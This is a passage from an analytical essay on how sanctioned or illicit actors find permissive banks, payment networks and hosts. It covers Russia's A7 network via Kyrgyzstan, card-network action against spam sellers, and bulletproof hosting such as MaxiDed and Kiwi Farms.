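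Much of the money is cash. Rowley and Baghdasaryan (2026), in *Sanctions-evading China-bound billions turn untraceable in Moscow*, report that A7 took in at least 283 tons of rouble banknotes, worth more than $14 billion, between November 2024 and July 2025. Customers carried the cash in bags to payment brokers at wholesale markets such as Sadovod in Moscow. The system developed because Chinese banks had become more cautious about Russia. Cash has no record of its previous owners, so a foreign investigator who traces a payment back to A7 may be unable to trace it further.

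Estimates of the network's size differ widely because they measure different things.

| Whose figure | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A7 | All transactions, by its own account | Up to January 2026 | $91.5 billion |
| FinCEN | Payments through sub-agents | January 2025 to June 2026 | Over $17 billion |
| ICIJ and Proekt | Cash roubles received | November 2024 to July 2025 | Over $14 billion |
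| British government | Trading in A7's rouble-backed token on one exchange | Four months | $9.3 billion |

The first two figures appear in *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), which reproduces the US Treasury's announcement. A7 claimed to handle more than 2,000 transactions a day and a volume equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025, but a company looking for clients has an incentive to claim a high volume. FinCEN found less than a fifth of that amount over a longer period, though its investigators could not see everything. The British figure, reported by the Times of Central Asia, is the least informative about trade because the same tokens can change hands many times.

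Even the lower figures are large. The cash alone comes to about $1.6 billion a month, close to the rate at which Danske's Estonian branch moved non-residents' dollars through New York at its peak. FinCEN's total is a little over $900 million a month. Unlike the Estonian branch, A7 reached this size while governments on three continents were looking for such a channel.

### How Kyrgyzstan became useful

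Kyrgyzstan's banks had dollar accounts and customers in Russia, and its government hadn't joined the sanctions. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Keremet Bank, saying the bank had coordinated with Russian officials and PSB on a scheme for cross-border transfers. Within days Visa restricted Keremet's cards to the bank's own cash machines and terminals. In August the United Kingdom sanctioned another bank, Capital Bank of Central Asia, and several cryptocurrency firms.

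Cryptocurrency use in Kyrgyzstan then grew very quickly. Transactions in virtual assets exceeded $31 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure and well above the country's annual output, according to *The boom in virtual assets in Kyrgyzstan* (2026) by OSW, a research centre in Warsaw. OSW estimates that up to 90% of the transactions only convert ordinary money, including roubles, into tokens such as those pegged to the US dollar. More than 100 licensed firms offer this service, most of them in effect exchange offices. For comparison, Russian firms and individuals sent $2.8 billion to Kyrgyzstan through banks in 2023.

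The timing suggests that Russian payments moved from banks, which were restricting them, to exchange offices, which had less to lose. The timing doesn't prove this, because the $31 billion includes business unconnected with Russia and may count the same money more than once. But OSW also attributes the boom largely to sanctions, and notes that Kyrgyz firms with Russian partners had begun paying even salaries in virtual currency.

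OSW thinks the Kyrgyz government enforces its rules on virtual assets weakly, probably on purpose. In 2025, the government gave state-owned Keremet the exclusive right to trade in roubles. Keremet had already lost its access to dollars, so its $D$ in the inequality above was close to zero and another penalty would hardly hurt it. Concentrating this risky business there could keep it away from banks that still had access to dollars. That benefit may explain the reform, but it is unclear whether the government intended it, and Kyrgyz officials deny that the country helps Russia evade sanctions.

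The threat of secondary sanctions is strongest before they are imposed. A bank that has already been sanctioned has a strong incentive to specialise in customers no other bank will take, provided it can still find partners of its own.

### From threatening banks to threatening a country

In April 2026 the EU went beyond acting against individual Kyrgyz companies. For the first time, it used its power to restrict exports to a whole country that others use to evade sanctions, banning the sale to Kyrgyzstan of computer-controlled machine tools and certain radio equipment. The Insider reports that talks on better border checks had produced nothing. President Sadyr Japarov accused the EU of double standards. In July the EU's 21st sanctions package banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank connected to Russia's alternative to SWIFT and tightened export restrictions on several companies in the country.

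While sanctions hit only the intermediary, the rest of Kyrgyzstan gained from the trade that passed through, or at least didn't lose by it. A ban on machine tools also hurts a Bishkek factory that has never sold anything to Russia. The factory's owner, the banks and the ministries then have a reason to want the intermediaries gone, which they didn't have when Russian trade was only bringing in fees.

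Soon afterwards, in May, the government ordered 50 businesses to close. In August it began forcibly liquidating 19 more, chosen from about 40 it had reviewed. Its first deputy prime minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, said that Western partners supplied information about suspicious companies and that Kyrgyz authorities then investigated them.

Banks acted on a larger scale. By June two state banks had cut off more than 130 companies and were checking about 80 others, according to Radio Azattyk. Between July and mid-August one of them, Eldik Bank, dropped about 109 companies, and another state bank, ABank, dropped about 35. The newspaper Vecherny Bishkek reported on 5 October that more than 220 companies had lost their accounts and that the authorities were preparing a blacklist. These counts seem to overlap, so they can't be added together.

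On 22 October the president's envoy for sanctions, Bakyt Sydykov, told foreign diplomats in Bishkek that 52 companies had stopped operating, that forced liquidation had begun for 57, and that 25 were under investigation. State banks had decided to stop serving more than 240 accounts, and the government was bringing in the American consultancy Kroll to assess the banks' checks, as K-News' *Санкционные риски* (2026) reports. The economy ministry repeated the figure of 52 the following week and said it was ready to work closely with the EU, Britain and the United States, according to Radio Azattyk.

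A bank's decision to end a relationship doesn't prove that it has closed the account, and even a closed account doesn't prove that the payments have stopped. The authorities have not published the companies' names or the allegations against each, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 52 worked for A7 or whether their owners have registered replacements. Secrecy also weakens the deterrent for honest traders, who don't know what to avoid, and prevents banks in neighbouring countries from refusing the same customers.

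The planned blacklist could remedy some of this inside Kyrgyzstan by making it harder for a company that Eldik Bank has rejected to move to another Kyrgyz bank. It would do little about a company that moves to Kazakhstan, or an owner who sets up a new company under another name.

Fear of losing correspondents drove the banks more than their own government did. The Times of Central Asia points out that foreign correspondents may drop a bank that looks risky before any government sanctions it. In May, the economist Iskender Sharsheyev called this de-risking and warned that it was making payments more expensive for the whole country. Honest importers in Bishkek have borne some of the harm, as Somali families did when British and American banks closed the accounts of remittance companies.

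### The United States goes after the sub-agents

The US Treasury sanctioned A7 and its token in August 2025. Five months later, A7 claimed to have handled $91.5 billion, and FinCEN traced payments through its sub-agents until June 2026. Listing the company by name was evidently not enough to stop the payments, because its name does not appear on them.

On 1 October 2026 the Treasury took a further step and designated A7 a "significant transnational criminal organization", with immediate effect. FinCEN also proposed a rule, under a law against Russian money laundering, that would prohibit US financial institutions from sending funds in transactions involving A7's sub-agents, and it gave banks a list of warning signs. The rule needed a 30-day public comment period after its formal publication, so the announcement itself did not ban any transfers.

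The proposal resembles the one against the Latvian bank ABLV, but A7 is a harder target. ABLV was a single institution with a public name, foreign depositors who could panic, and a regulator that could freeze it. A7 collects banknotes from customers in a Moscow market, the Russian authorities protect it, and it can replace a sub-agent that it loses. If there are 300 sub-agents, for example, each has handled an average of about $57 million of the $17 billion that FinCEN found, so losing one would do little damage. The shell-company experiments suggest that buying a replacement company takes about ten emails.

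The replacement also needs a bank account and enough trading history to make its payments look normal, which takes longer. If banks apply FinCEN's warning signs well, each sub-agent will last less time. A7 can respond by keeping many sub-agents at once, but somebody has to run each spare company, supply it with documents and trust it with money.

A7 has also been looking for new places to operate. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that A7 was building infrastructure in Africa and that a deputy chairman of PSB had attended the opening of its office in Nigeria. The EU sanctioned him in July, along with the head of A7's token and two related companies. The timing of the expansion fits displacement from Kyrgyzstan, although a firm that wants to serve Russian trade with Africa would have reason to open an office there anyway.

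### How much depends on the patron

Russia looks like a very favourable case for the claim that one permissive counterparty is enough. Few customers have ever been refused so often by so many banks, yet Russian payments still go through. Each time one set of banks became stricter, payments moved elsewhere: from Western banks to large Chinese and Turkish ones, then to small provincial banks and agents, then to Kyrgyz banks and exchange offices, and perhaps now to Africa. Premise 3 has held at every step, although the permissive counterparty changed each time.

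Yet Russia was also an unusually strong customer. A state bank owned part of the network, a development corporation supported it, the police left couriers carrying bags of cash alone, and the president appeared at the opening. Russia also had a large volume of payments to move. If A7 kept only 1% of the $91.5 billion it says it handled, it would earn $915 million, enough to pay for many companies and offices. A customer who needed to move $100,000 a year could not justify building such a system, and no government would build one for them.

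A small customer might not have to build its own payment channel, however, if it can use somebody else's. The Treasury says that A7's sub-agents also served Iran's central bank and Revolutionary Guards, armed groups that Iran supports, and cybercriminals such as ransomware gangs, who lock victims' files and demand payment. One sub-agent received nearly $140 million while working with participants in Iran's covert oil trade. Ransomware gangs have no state development bank behind them, and Russia did not create A7 for them. If the Treasury is right, they bought access to a channel whose fixed costs others had already covered.

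So a channel like this one may need a patron to create it, even if its users don't each need one. The people who run the channel, rather than the banks, then have to decide whether to accept an outsider, and they have a reason to be selective. According to Meduza, Washington formally imposed the October measures as part of its sanctions on Iran, so A7's additional customers helped bring a new penalty on a network that Russia needs for its own trade. A careful operator might refuse small, troublesome clients because the fee is too small to justify risking the rest of the business, which is much the same reason that a bank in Istanbul refuses Russian clients.

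Russia's size also makes evasion harder, because payments equal to several per cent of a large country's foreign trade are difficult to hide. Its importers need specific machines and parts, and the manufacturers may ask who is buying. A customer that needs only modest sums and can buy from many suppliers gives investigators less to notice, and may never need anything as elaborate as A7. For that customer, the surcharge is the more relevant figure. An extra 6.5% or 9.5% on each payment would ruin a business with thin margins, but a customer with low costs could pay it and carry on.

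## When can a partial block on payments work?

Russia could build its own payment channel because it is a state with a huge volume of trade. People who sell counterfeit watches and unlicensed pills through spam email lack both advantages, and their customers are mostly consumers in Western countries who expect to pay by card. In 2010 a group of computer scientists, many at the University of California, San Diego, studied these sellers as a supply chain and looked for the supplier hardest to replace. Their findings are the strongest evidence against the argument that one permissive counterparty is enough.

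A spammer usually works on commission for a sales programme, a business that designs the online shops, takes the payments and arranges delivery. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) follows one sale from start to finish. A network of hijacked computers sent out an email advertising Viagra, which linked to a shop belonging to a programme in Russia. The shop had bought its domain name from a Russian registrar, and a machine in Brazil served its pages. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the card payment, and the order arrived from India ten days later. Registrars, hosts and banks each form a tier, and the programme needed a willing supplier in every tier.

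### Three months of spam

Between August and October 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They visited sites covering 98% of the addresses and grouped the shops by site design. The shops for drugs, replica luxury goods and software used about 69,000 domain names but belonged to only 45 sales programmes.

A website doesn't show which bank takes its payments, so the researchers made purchases to find out. They paid with prepaid Visa cards from a company that gave them the transaction records, which identify the seller's acquiring bank. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 got far enough to reveal the bank, 56 went through in full, and 49 led to a delivery.

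| Tier | Suppliers | Concentration | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | About 900 accredited | One had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web hosts | Thousands, plus millions of hijacked computers | One hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month |
| Acquiring banks | Thousands, but only 13 found serving these sellers | Three served over 95% of the advertised goods | At least five days, plus fees and withheld revenue |

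The figures in the second column are not directly comparable, because 900 is the number of registrars that existed and 13 is the number of banks found in 76 purchases. The sellers used more than 80 registrars and more than 450 hosting networks. Both numbers are still far above 13, though more purchases would probably have uncovered more banks. The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales. It is also based on the assumption that every shop in a programme uses the same bank, which the purchases supported with two exceptions.

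The sellers' later behaviour is better evidence that willing banks were scarce. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen. Three of the largest drug programmes moved to it from the same Azerbaijani bank in late January 2011.

If all of the thousands of other banks would have refused these sellers, coverage was already above 99%, yet the sellers were doing good business. So far this is what the argument about permissive counterparties predicts.

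### What a closed account costs

Domain registration was concentrated, as banking was, with a single Russian registrar having sold almost 40% of the domains. Persuading it to cancel them would have disabled a large part of the trade for a day or so, but the sellers could have bought new names elsewhere within minutes. Levchenko and colleagues had found in an earlier study that spammers adapted easily when registrars acted against them. They therefore judge an intervention by the seller's switching cost, including the revenue lost while looking for a replacement, rather than by concentration alone.

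Banks differ on that measure because a merchant who wants a card account has to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor, which takes days or weeks. Some processors speed this up by putting the merchant's sales through their own accounts, but the researchers could not find one that would do so in under five days.

The seller can also lose money that the bank is holding. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by much the same group, explains that providers of risky accounts commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines if the seller disappears. If the bank closes the account over a complaint of criminal activity, the seller may lose the whole reserve.

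Suppose that the bank holds back a share $h$ of sales for $T$ months, and that the account lasts $L$ months before the bank closes it and keeps the reserve. If sales are steady, the seller loses the following share of everything it sold through the account:

$$h \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{T}{L}\right).$$

With $h$ = 10% and $T$ = 6 months, a seller loses 2.5% of its sales if its account lasts two years and the full 10% if it lasts six months or less. For a seller with sales of $500,000 a month, $300,000 is at risk after half a year, and McCoy and colleagues put the reserve above $1 million in many cases. The seller also pays a processing fee, which can exceed 10% for risky merchants, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and a commission of about 40% to whoever sent the spam.

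An investigator can start this process with a purchase costing a few tens of dollars. Here the authorities can find and remove a supplier more cheaply than the customer can replace it, whereas the reverse was true in most of the cases described so far.

### Complaints by the owners of the brands

*Click Trajectories* proposed using this advantage at the buyer's end. Pressing the sellers' banks directly would probably have been slow, and some of the trade may have been legal where those banks were. American card-issuing banks could instead have refused to pay the identified banks for certain kinds of online purchase. The sellers' banks could have stayed as permissive as before, but they could not have collected money from American customers for those purchases. Premise 3 of the original argument would have remained true, but premise 2, that any one counterparty is enough, would have failed.

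The campaign that followed went through the sellers' banks after all, but used the card networks to speed up the process. A company whose brand was being counterfeited bought something from an offending shop and sent the evidence to Visa or Mastercard. The network identified the shop's acquiring bank and told it to deal with the shop or face a fine. In nearly all cases, the shop's account went out of use within 30 days of a complaint.

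McCoy and colleagues followed the results for about two years by trying to buy from 25 drug programmes and 15 programmes selling counterfeit software. They completed 429 orders through 30 banks, and another 247 attempts failed. They obtained records of roughly 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 programmes. Whenever an account stopped being used, they checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

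| Next purchase from the programme | Accounts with a complaint (48) | Accounts without one (185) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through another bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further successful purchase | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

The clearest effect of a complaint was to drive the seller to another bank. More than a third of the programmes carried on with a different account at the same bank when there was no complaint, compared with a tenth after one. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 48 accounts.

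The last row is much weaker evidence. The difference between 21% and 18% could easily be chance, and for the drug programmes alone it is reversed, with 13% ending after a complaint and 18% without one. Complaints went with more endings only among the software programmes, in 6 of 16 cases compared with 8 of 44 without one. An ending also means only that the researchers could not buy anything more, and some sellers had learned to recognise test purchases. On these numbers alone, complaints made sellers move, but it isn't clear that they made sellers stop.

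### Why the software sellers closed

Other evidence shows that many of the software sellers did stop. In November 2011 a major software manufacturer began complaining about the accounts of every such programme. Until then, four banks had handled the payments of 13 programmes. The sellers rushed to find other banks, and over the following months the researchers saw payments pass through eleven new ones. The operators of one programme told their partners that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. A participant in a Russian-speaking forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software.

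One of the four original banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, got into serious trouble at about the same time for reasons unrelated to the complaints, so the campaign was not the only cause of the scramble. But a seller who loses a bank for unrelated reasons can usually settle at the next one, and these sellers couldn't because the manufacturer complained about each new account as soon as it appeared. McCoy and colleagues think this persistence was decisive. Even a bank that specialises in risky merchants doesn't want a customer who is certain to bring a complaint within weeks.

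Premise 3 was true in its weaker sense for almost all of this episode, since some bank was accepting the sellers until near the end. Eleven acceptances were not enough because none of them lasted. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a customer can replace its permissive counterparties for less than it earns, and this assumption failed.

Drug sellers dealt with the same card networks and had equally few alternatives to cards, but most of them survived the period. Their market was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less consistent. Some were also better prepared. One programme used accounts at four banks over the same few months, which costs more but keeps the business running if one account is closed. Account closures still hurt drug sellers. Several programmes shut down, and in March 2012 someone who advertised for them wrote that Visa was "burning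 us with napalm" and complained of widespread declined payments.

Neither group could do without card payments. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier study of a large online pharmacy that received over 95% of its revenue through card networks. When sellers lost their accounts, some offered bank transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin instead, but all reports indicate that this failed for software sellers. The sellers could use other payment systems, and paid their own partners through them. But a buyer who had to learn a new way to pay for a $60 program could buy it from someone else or give up. A substitute payment firm therefore has to be acceptable to the seller's customers as well as to the seller.

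### How sellers adapted

The sellers who remained tried to make test purchases harder, remove the grounds for complaints, or hide what they were selling. Each tactic had drawbacks for them. One drug programme began demanding photo identification from new customers, and one of its partners reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its misuse. They went on selling counterfeits of other brands, so a joint campaign by several manufacturers would have closed this gap.

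Concealment is more worrying for gatekeepers. Every card payment carries a code for the merchant's line of business. When the research began, about 90% of the drug sellers' payments had the right code. After Visa announced closer scrutiny of online pharmacies, that share fell steadily, to just over 30% in the last two months of the study. Part of the trade had become less visible instead of disappearing, as happened when cash replaced bank transfers to Somalia. But miscoding itself breaks the card networks' rules, so discovering it gives a bank reason to close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

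### Thousands of banks under one contract

A government that wants its rules to cover banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius has to persuade three other governments or threaten sanctions. A card network already has a contract with each bank. Mastercard's rules allow a bank to handle card payments only under a licence. Before accepting a merchant, the bank must verify that the business is genuine and complies with the law. The bank carries the main responsibility for its merchants and cannot limit that responsibility through an agreement with them.

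The penalties are also contractual. If a bank submits payments for a merchant with which it has no valid agreement, Mastercard may charge it up to $2,500 per merchant for each day from the first, or up to $912,500 per merchant over a full year. Mastercard can also require the bank to provide security. If the bank doesn't do so satisfactorily, Mastercard can take money that other banks owe it, without first winning a lawsuit in the bank's own country. As a last resort, Mastercard can bar the bank from handling merchants' payments.

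The inequality from the Russian case also applies here, with access to the card network in place of access to dollars. A bank earns far more from its hotels and supermarkets than from a few pill sellers, so even a small risk of losing that access should outweigh the pill sellers' fees. Card networks also have better information than correspondent banks, which mostly see a lax bank's payments without knowing its customers. A card network's records identify the merchant's account in every transaction, so the network can have one merchant removed without affecting the bank's honest customers.

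Yet most of this system already existed in 2010, when three banks were serving over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any pressure the networks were applying was not enough. Contract rules, like statutes, provide coverage only if someone enforces them. In 2011, Visa classified online drug sales as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks that signed new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners, who were losing sales, also began that year to pay for the test purchases that showed which accounts to close.

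The second change is harder to reproduce elsewhere. A software company has a strong motive to look for people selling its products, and it can recognise a counterfeit when it buys one. If a seller offers an honest service but nobody is legally responsible for the seller, no company has an obvious reason to complain, and a test purchase would show only that the service works.

### What has changed since 2012

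The networks have made more of the checking routine. Visa now requires banks to register merchants in high-risk trades and to certify every quarter that these merchants comply with the law and with Visa's programme. According to Equifax's *The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* (2026), Visa also monitors the share of payments that customers dispute. It treats a rate of 0.5% to 0.7% as above standard for an acquiring bank, and a rate of 2.2% or more as excessive for a single merchant. Mastercard tightened its rules on 24 July 2026. Banks must now start investigating a merchant within 72 hours of signs that it is running a scam, and must cut it off immediately if they confirm the scam, as Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* reports.

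These rules should considerably shorten the life of a fraudulent merchant's account. They would do less against the sellers in the two studies, who usually delivered what people had ordered and took care to avoid disputes. Monitoring based on buyers' complaints reveals little about a merchant whose customers are satisfied and whose owner is unknown.

A weak point that McCoy and colleagues described in 2012 remains. Instead of contracting with every merchant, a bank can rely on a payment facilitator, a registered firm that signs up merchants, holds their contracts and passes their payments to the bank. These firms make it much easier for small businesses to accept cards, but they also add another set of checks between the bank and the merchant, with the same weakness as nested accounts in correspondent banking. Some payment firms have continued to serve fraudsters. In a letter to Visa, the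 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) cites eleven cases from 2019 to 2025 that it or the government brought against payment firms and related businesses over consumer fraud.

The largest uncertainty is whether customers still depend on cards. Bitcoin didn't work for the software sellers in 2012, when few people owned any and its price was unstable. Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, remove the price problem. Cryptonewz's *Legacy Payment Processors Charge Adult Sites a Fortune* (2024) describes the founder of an AI sexting site, MyPeach.AI, who turned to stablecoins because ordinary processors were expensive for such businesses. This doesn't show that the site's customers were willing to switch. But the growth of Kyrgyzstan's exchange offices suggests that businesses, at least, will pay in stablecoins when banks become difficult to use.

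The finding from 2012 probably still holds for anyone who sells cheap goods to the general public in the West. It is less certain for a seller whose customers are companies or already own cryptocurrency. It does not apply to someone who only needs to pay suppliers, because an acquiring bank's refusal only stops money coming in from cardholders.

### Lawful games and the Mastercard brand

A network that can cut counterfeiters off from thousands of banks can also cut off lawful businesses. On 11 July 2025, 404 Media reports, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam, Valve's large online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and attributed the decision to payment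 firms. On 23 July a smaller shop, itch.io, hid every game marked as adult from its listings, including games without the themes named in the letter.

Itch.io did not warn creators before hiding their adult games, and its founder said there had been no time to do so. GosuGamers' *Itch.io follows Steam in removing adult games amid pressure from payment processors* reports that the games stayed hidden during the shop's audit, and that their creators would have to confirm that their work met the payment processors' rules.

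It was hard to establish who had made the decision. GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) quotes both companies. Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly. Valve said it had told its payment processors that its policy since 2018 was to sell games that were legal to distribute, and that the processors had rejected this, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

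The two accounts are compatible. Rule 5.12.7 is headed "Illegal or Brand-damaging Transactions", which suggests that a transaction can break it without being illegal. Mastercard (2022) already included a rule under that heading, so the rule was not written for the campaign. A bank that reads the rule and remembers the fines has good reason to refuse anything doubtful, even if nobody at Mastercard asks it to. The same caution led correspondents to drop whole countries. The processor then blames the network, the network says it has required nothing, and the shop has nobody to appeal to.

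Several scholars have objected to this arrangement. Drawing on 16 interviews with experts and visits to three industry conferences, *Controlling the keys to the Golden City* (2026) concludes that Visa's and Mastercard's rules for adult websites go beyond what the law requires, and that the companies do not answer to the people affected. *The definitional creep* (2025) finds that the networks put their brands' reputations first when they decide which sexual content people can sell. *Censoring Sex* attributes this power to the small number of firms in online payments and argues that small businesses and individuals suffer most. That fits the events of July 2025, when the smaller shop hid far more of its catalogue than the larger one.

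Defenders of the networks can answer that a private company need not lend its name to every legal product, and that some of the games were repellent. They can also point out that selling the counterfeit goods in the spam studies may have been legal in some of the countries where the sellers' banks were. If the networks had enforced only the law of each bank's own country, the 2011 campaign might have failed in the very places where it was needed. Critics object to the networks' ability to go further than local law, but that ability also makes the networks useful against permissive counterparties.

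A narrower power would keep much of the benefit. A network could, for example, refuse only sales that are illegal where the buyer lives, give the merchant its reasons, and let the merchant appeal to someone at the network. It could still have acted against most counterfeit software and unlicensed drugs, and Valve would have known whom to appeal to. In its public statements, Mastercard has moved some way towards the first condition. Its general counsel, Hall (2026), wrote in July that a recent warning to banks about vaping products concerned only sales that lacked the necessary US authorisation or broke state laws. After receiving more information about the merchants involved, Mastercard paused the penalties to give the banks more time.

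Broad refusals may also help the permissive firms that gatekeepers want to eliminate. Lawful merchants that most processors refuse still need someone to take their payments, and specialists will do it for a higher fee. The Outline reported that sites open to the adult industry took 15% to 50% of performers' earnings, partly to cover higher processing fees. A processor with a steady income from lawful but unpopular customers can stay in business without serving criminals, but it has the banking relationships and experience that criminals would want to use.

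American officials have begun to discourage payment companies from refusing customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against denying financial services to people because of their political or religious beliefs or "lawful business activities". In March 2026 the FTC warned Visa that such refusals could break consumer protection law, and that Visa could be liable for facilitating refusals by the banks on its network. It also sent letters to Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. The letters focus on politics and religion, and don't forbid a network to exclude fraudsters. Still, networks that once risked trouble mainly for serving the wrong merchants can now get into trouble for refusals too, so they will probably want a clear legal basis before telling thousands of banks to turn away a new class of customer.

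## Will some host or marketplace always say yes?

For spammers in 2010, a web host was one of the cheapest suppliers to replace, at about $30 a month. Hosting therefore looks like the tier where premise 3, the claim that some counterparty will always accept the customer, is easiest to defend. But the firms that connect a host to the internet and process its payments can refuse it, much as a correspondent bank can refuse a lax bank.

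### What a host depends on

A host rents out computers that are reachable over the internet. It keeps them in a data centre, which supplies power and cooling and may belong to another company. Each computer needs an internet address. Regional registries allocate addresses to networks in blocks, and a host without its own block uses a larger firm's addresses. The host also needs transit, which means that another network carries its traffic to the rest of the internet. Small networks buy transit from bigger ones, and the Tier-1 networks are at the top. There are only about 15 of these in the world, according to Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*.

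Some hosts, known in the trade as bulletproof hosts, advertise that they ignore complaints about their customers. The early ones ran their own networks, so all the complaints led to the same addresses and the hosts were easy to find. In November 2008 two transit providers disconnected McColo, a Californian host that much of the world's spam depended on. Spam fell by roughly two thirds almost at once, but returned to its old level in about four months.

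Later bulletproof hosts rented servers from ordinary hosts and sublet them to their own customers. Those customers were then mixed in with thousands of honest ones, so a transit provider could no longer cut them off without cutting off everyone else.

### MaxiDed's accounts

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and seized its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses more than seven years of its orders and payments. Most research on such hosts relies on what outsiders can observe, so these records are unusually good evidence of how a permissive firm works.

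MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers at ordinary hosts, and it kept 20% of each sale. It owned no network or addresses itself. About a quarter of the 56,113 packages openly allowed some kind of abuse, from copyright infringement to spam. Customers bought only a fifth of these permissive packages, so Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand, not supply, limited the market.

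| What MaxiDed relied on | Number | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosts | 394 | 15 held half of the permissive servers sold, and 57 held 80% |
| Merchants | 14 | Two made 70% of the permissive sales |
| Payment methods | 23 | WebMoney and Bitcoin brought in 83% of revenue |

The merchants had hundreds of alternatives to the 15 leading hosts, so those hosts were not a chokepoint. The two leading merchants would have been better targets, but outsiders didn't know they existed. Payment was a more promising chokepoint for a time. MaxiDed gradually gave up PayPal, probably because PayPal could act against it, and relied heavily on WebMoney, an online payment service. By 2018 it also accepted various cryptocurrencies, and Bitcoin was about to overtake WebMoney as its largest source of revenue.

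Customers paid surprisingly little extra for a permissive host. The median price of a virtual server, which is a share of a larger machine, was $35 a month if the host allowed abuse and $25 if it didn't. A whole machine cost $146 instead of $95. Packages for the riskiest uses cost three and a half times as much as ordinary ones.

Customers paid in advance and bore the loss if the underlying host closed their server early. They typically rented the riskiest servers for a month at a time. About 19% of these servers were closed early, with a median loss of six days. If the average loss was similar, customers of these servers lost less than 4% of the time they had paid for. An agent that can cover its costs on a respectable server could probably cover them on a permissive one too, at least for the less risky uses.

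MaxiDed was in a weaker position. It made about $280,000 on revenue of $3.4 million over the whole period, before staff and office costs, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small rise in costs could make such a business unsustainable. However, its owners had another reason to keep it going. They also ran a file-sharing site, a major source of child sexual abuse material, which made more than $4 million and left about $400,000 of its MaxiDed bills unpaid. If costs had risen for every bulletproof host, customers already paying an extra $10 a month could also have paid more.

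### The forum that several networks refused

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people, many of them transgender or disabled. Unlike MaxiDed's customers, it couldn't hide, because its users had to be able to find it. Its enemies also flooded it with junk traffic, so it needed a firm such as Cloudflare to filter out the attacks.

Earlier refusals had made little difference. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal banned the forum in 2016, and hundreds of server providers did so between 2014 and 2019. In August 2022 a member made a false report that sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist, who then began a campaign to make technology firms drop the forum. Cloudflare dropped it on 3 September, DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, dropped it two days later, and a third protection firm, DiamWall, did so on 15 September.

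The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. It came back, then disappeared for another week in October after Zayo, a Tier-1 network, blocked it. At least three more Tier-1 networks blocked it intermittently. On 30 October it returned through other networks, and it stayed fairly stable for the rest of the year.

Kiwi Farms was down for about 15 of the 57 days between Cloudflare's refusal and the forum's second recovery, or about a quarter of the time, yet posts, active users and visits all fell by about half. Vu and colleagues found that 87% of casual users and half of the core members left, while those who stayed posted nearly as much as before. The forum's owner was determined to keep it running, but a business that lost half its customers might well have closed, even with a host willing to serve it.

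Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery largely to this determination. The campaigners' tweets fell from nearly 900 a day to almost none within weeks, and the activist declared the forum dead. Meanwhile, the forum's operators built their own protection against attacks and moved it to a hosting company that the forum's owner had founded. The forum had in effect become its own permissive host, although it still needed other networks to carry its traffic. By contrast, the software manufacturer that drove counterfeiters from bank to bank in 2011 succeeded partly because it kept complaining. Vu and colleagues doubt that even a series of court orders against suppliers would be very effective unless the authorities arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain a site.

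The suppliers with the most power were also reluctant to use it. Only two authorities issued the security certificates that the forum needed for its address on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software. In May 2023 one of them, the Greek authority Harica, announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the decision a day later, after receiving a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had. Refusing a customer achieves little when the firm has many competitors, but it comes close to deciding the customer's fate when there are hardly any, and firms may prefer to leave that decision to a court. Before it gave way, Cloudflare had said that it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion.

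### Sanctions against bulletproof hosts

Since 2025 governments have increasingly made these decisions themselves. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that served ransomware gangs, and Dutch police took 127 servers offline the next day. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In November the three governments that sanctioned Zservers also sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host.

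At least two of these hosts moved instead of closing. The security company Recorded Future found that Stark had transferred its business to a Dutch company under a new name around the time of the EU's decision. Aeza shifted part of its infrastructure to a British company, Hypercore. This gave Aeza about four and a half months before the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore in November.

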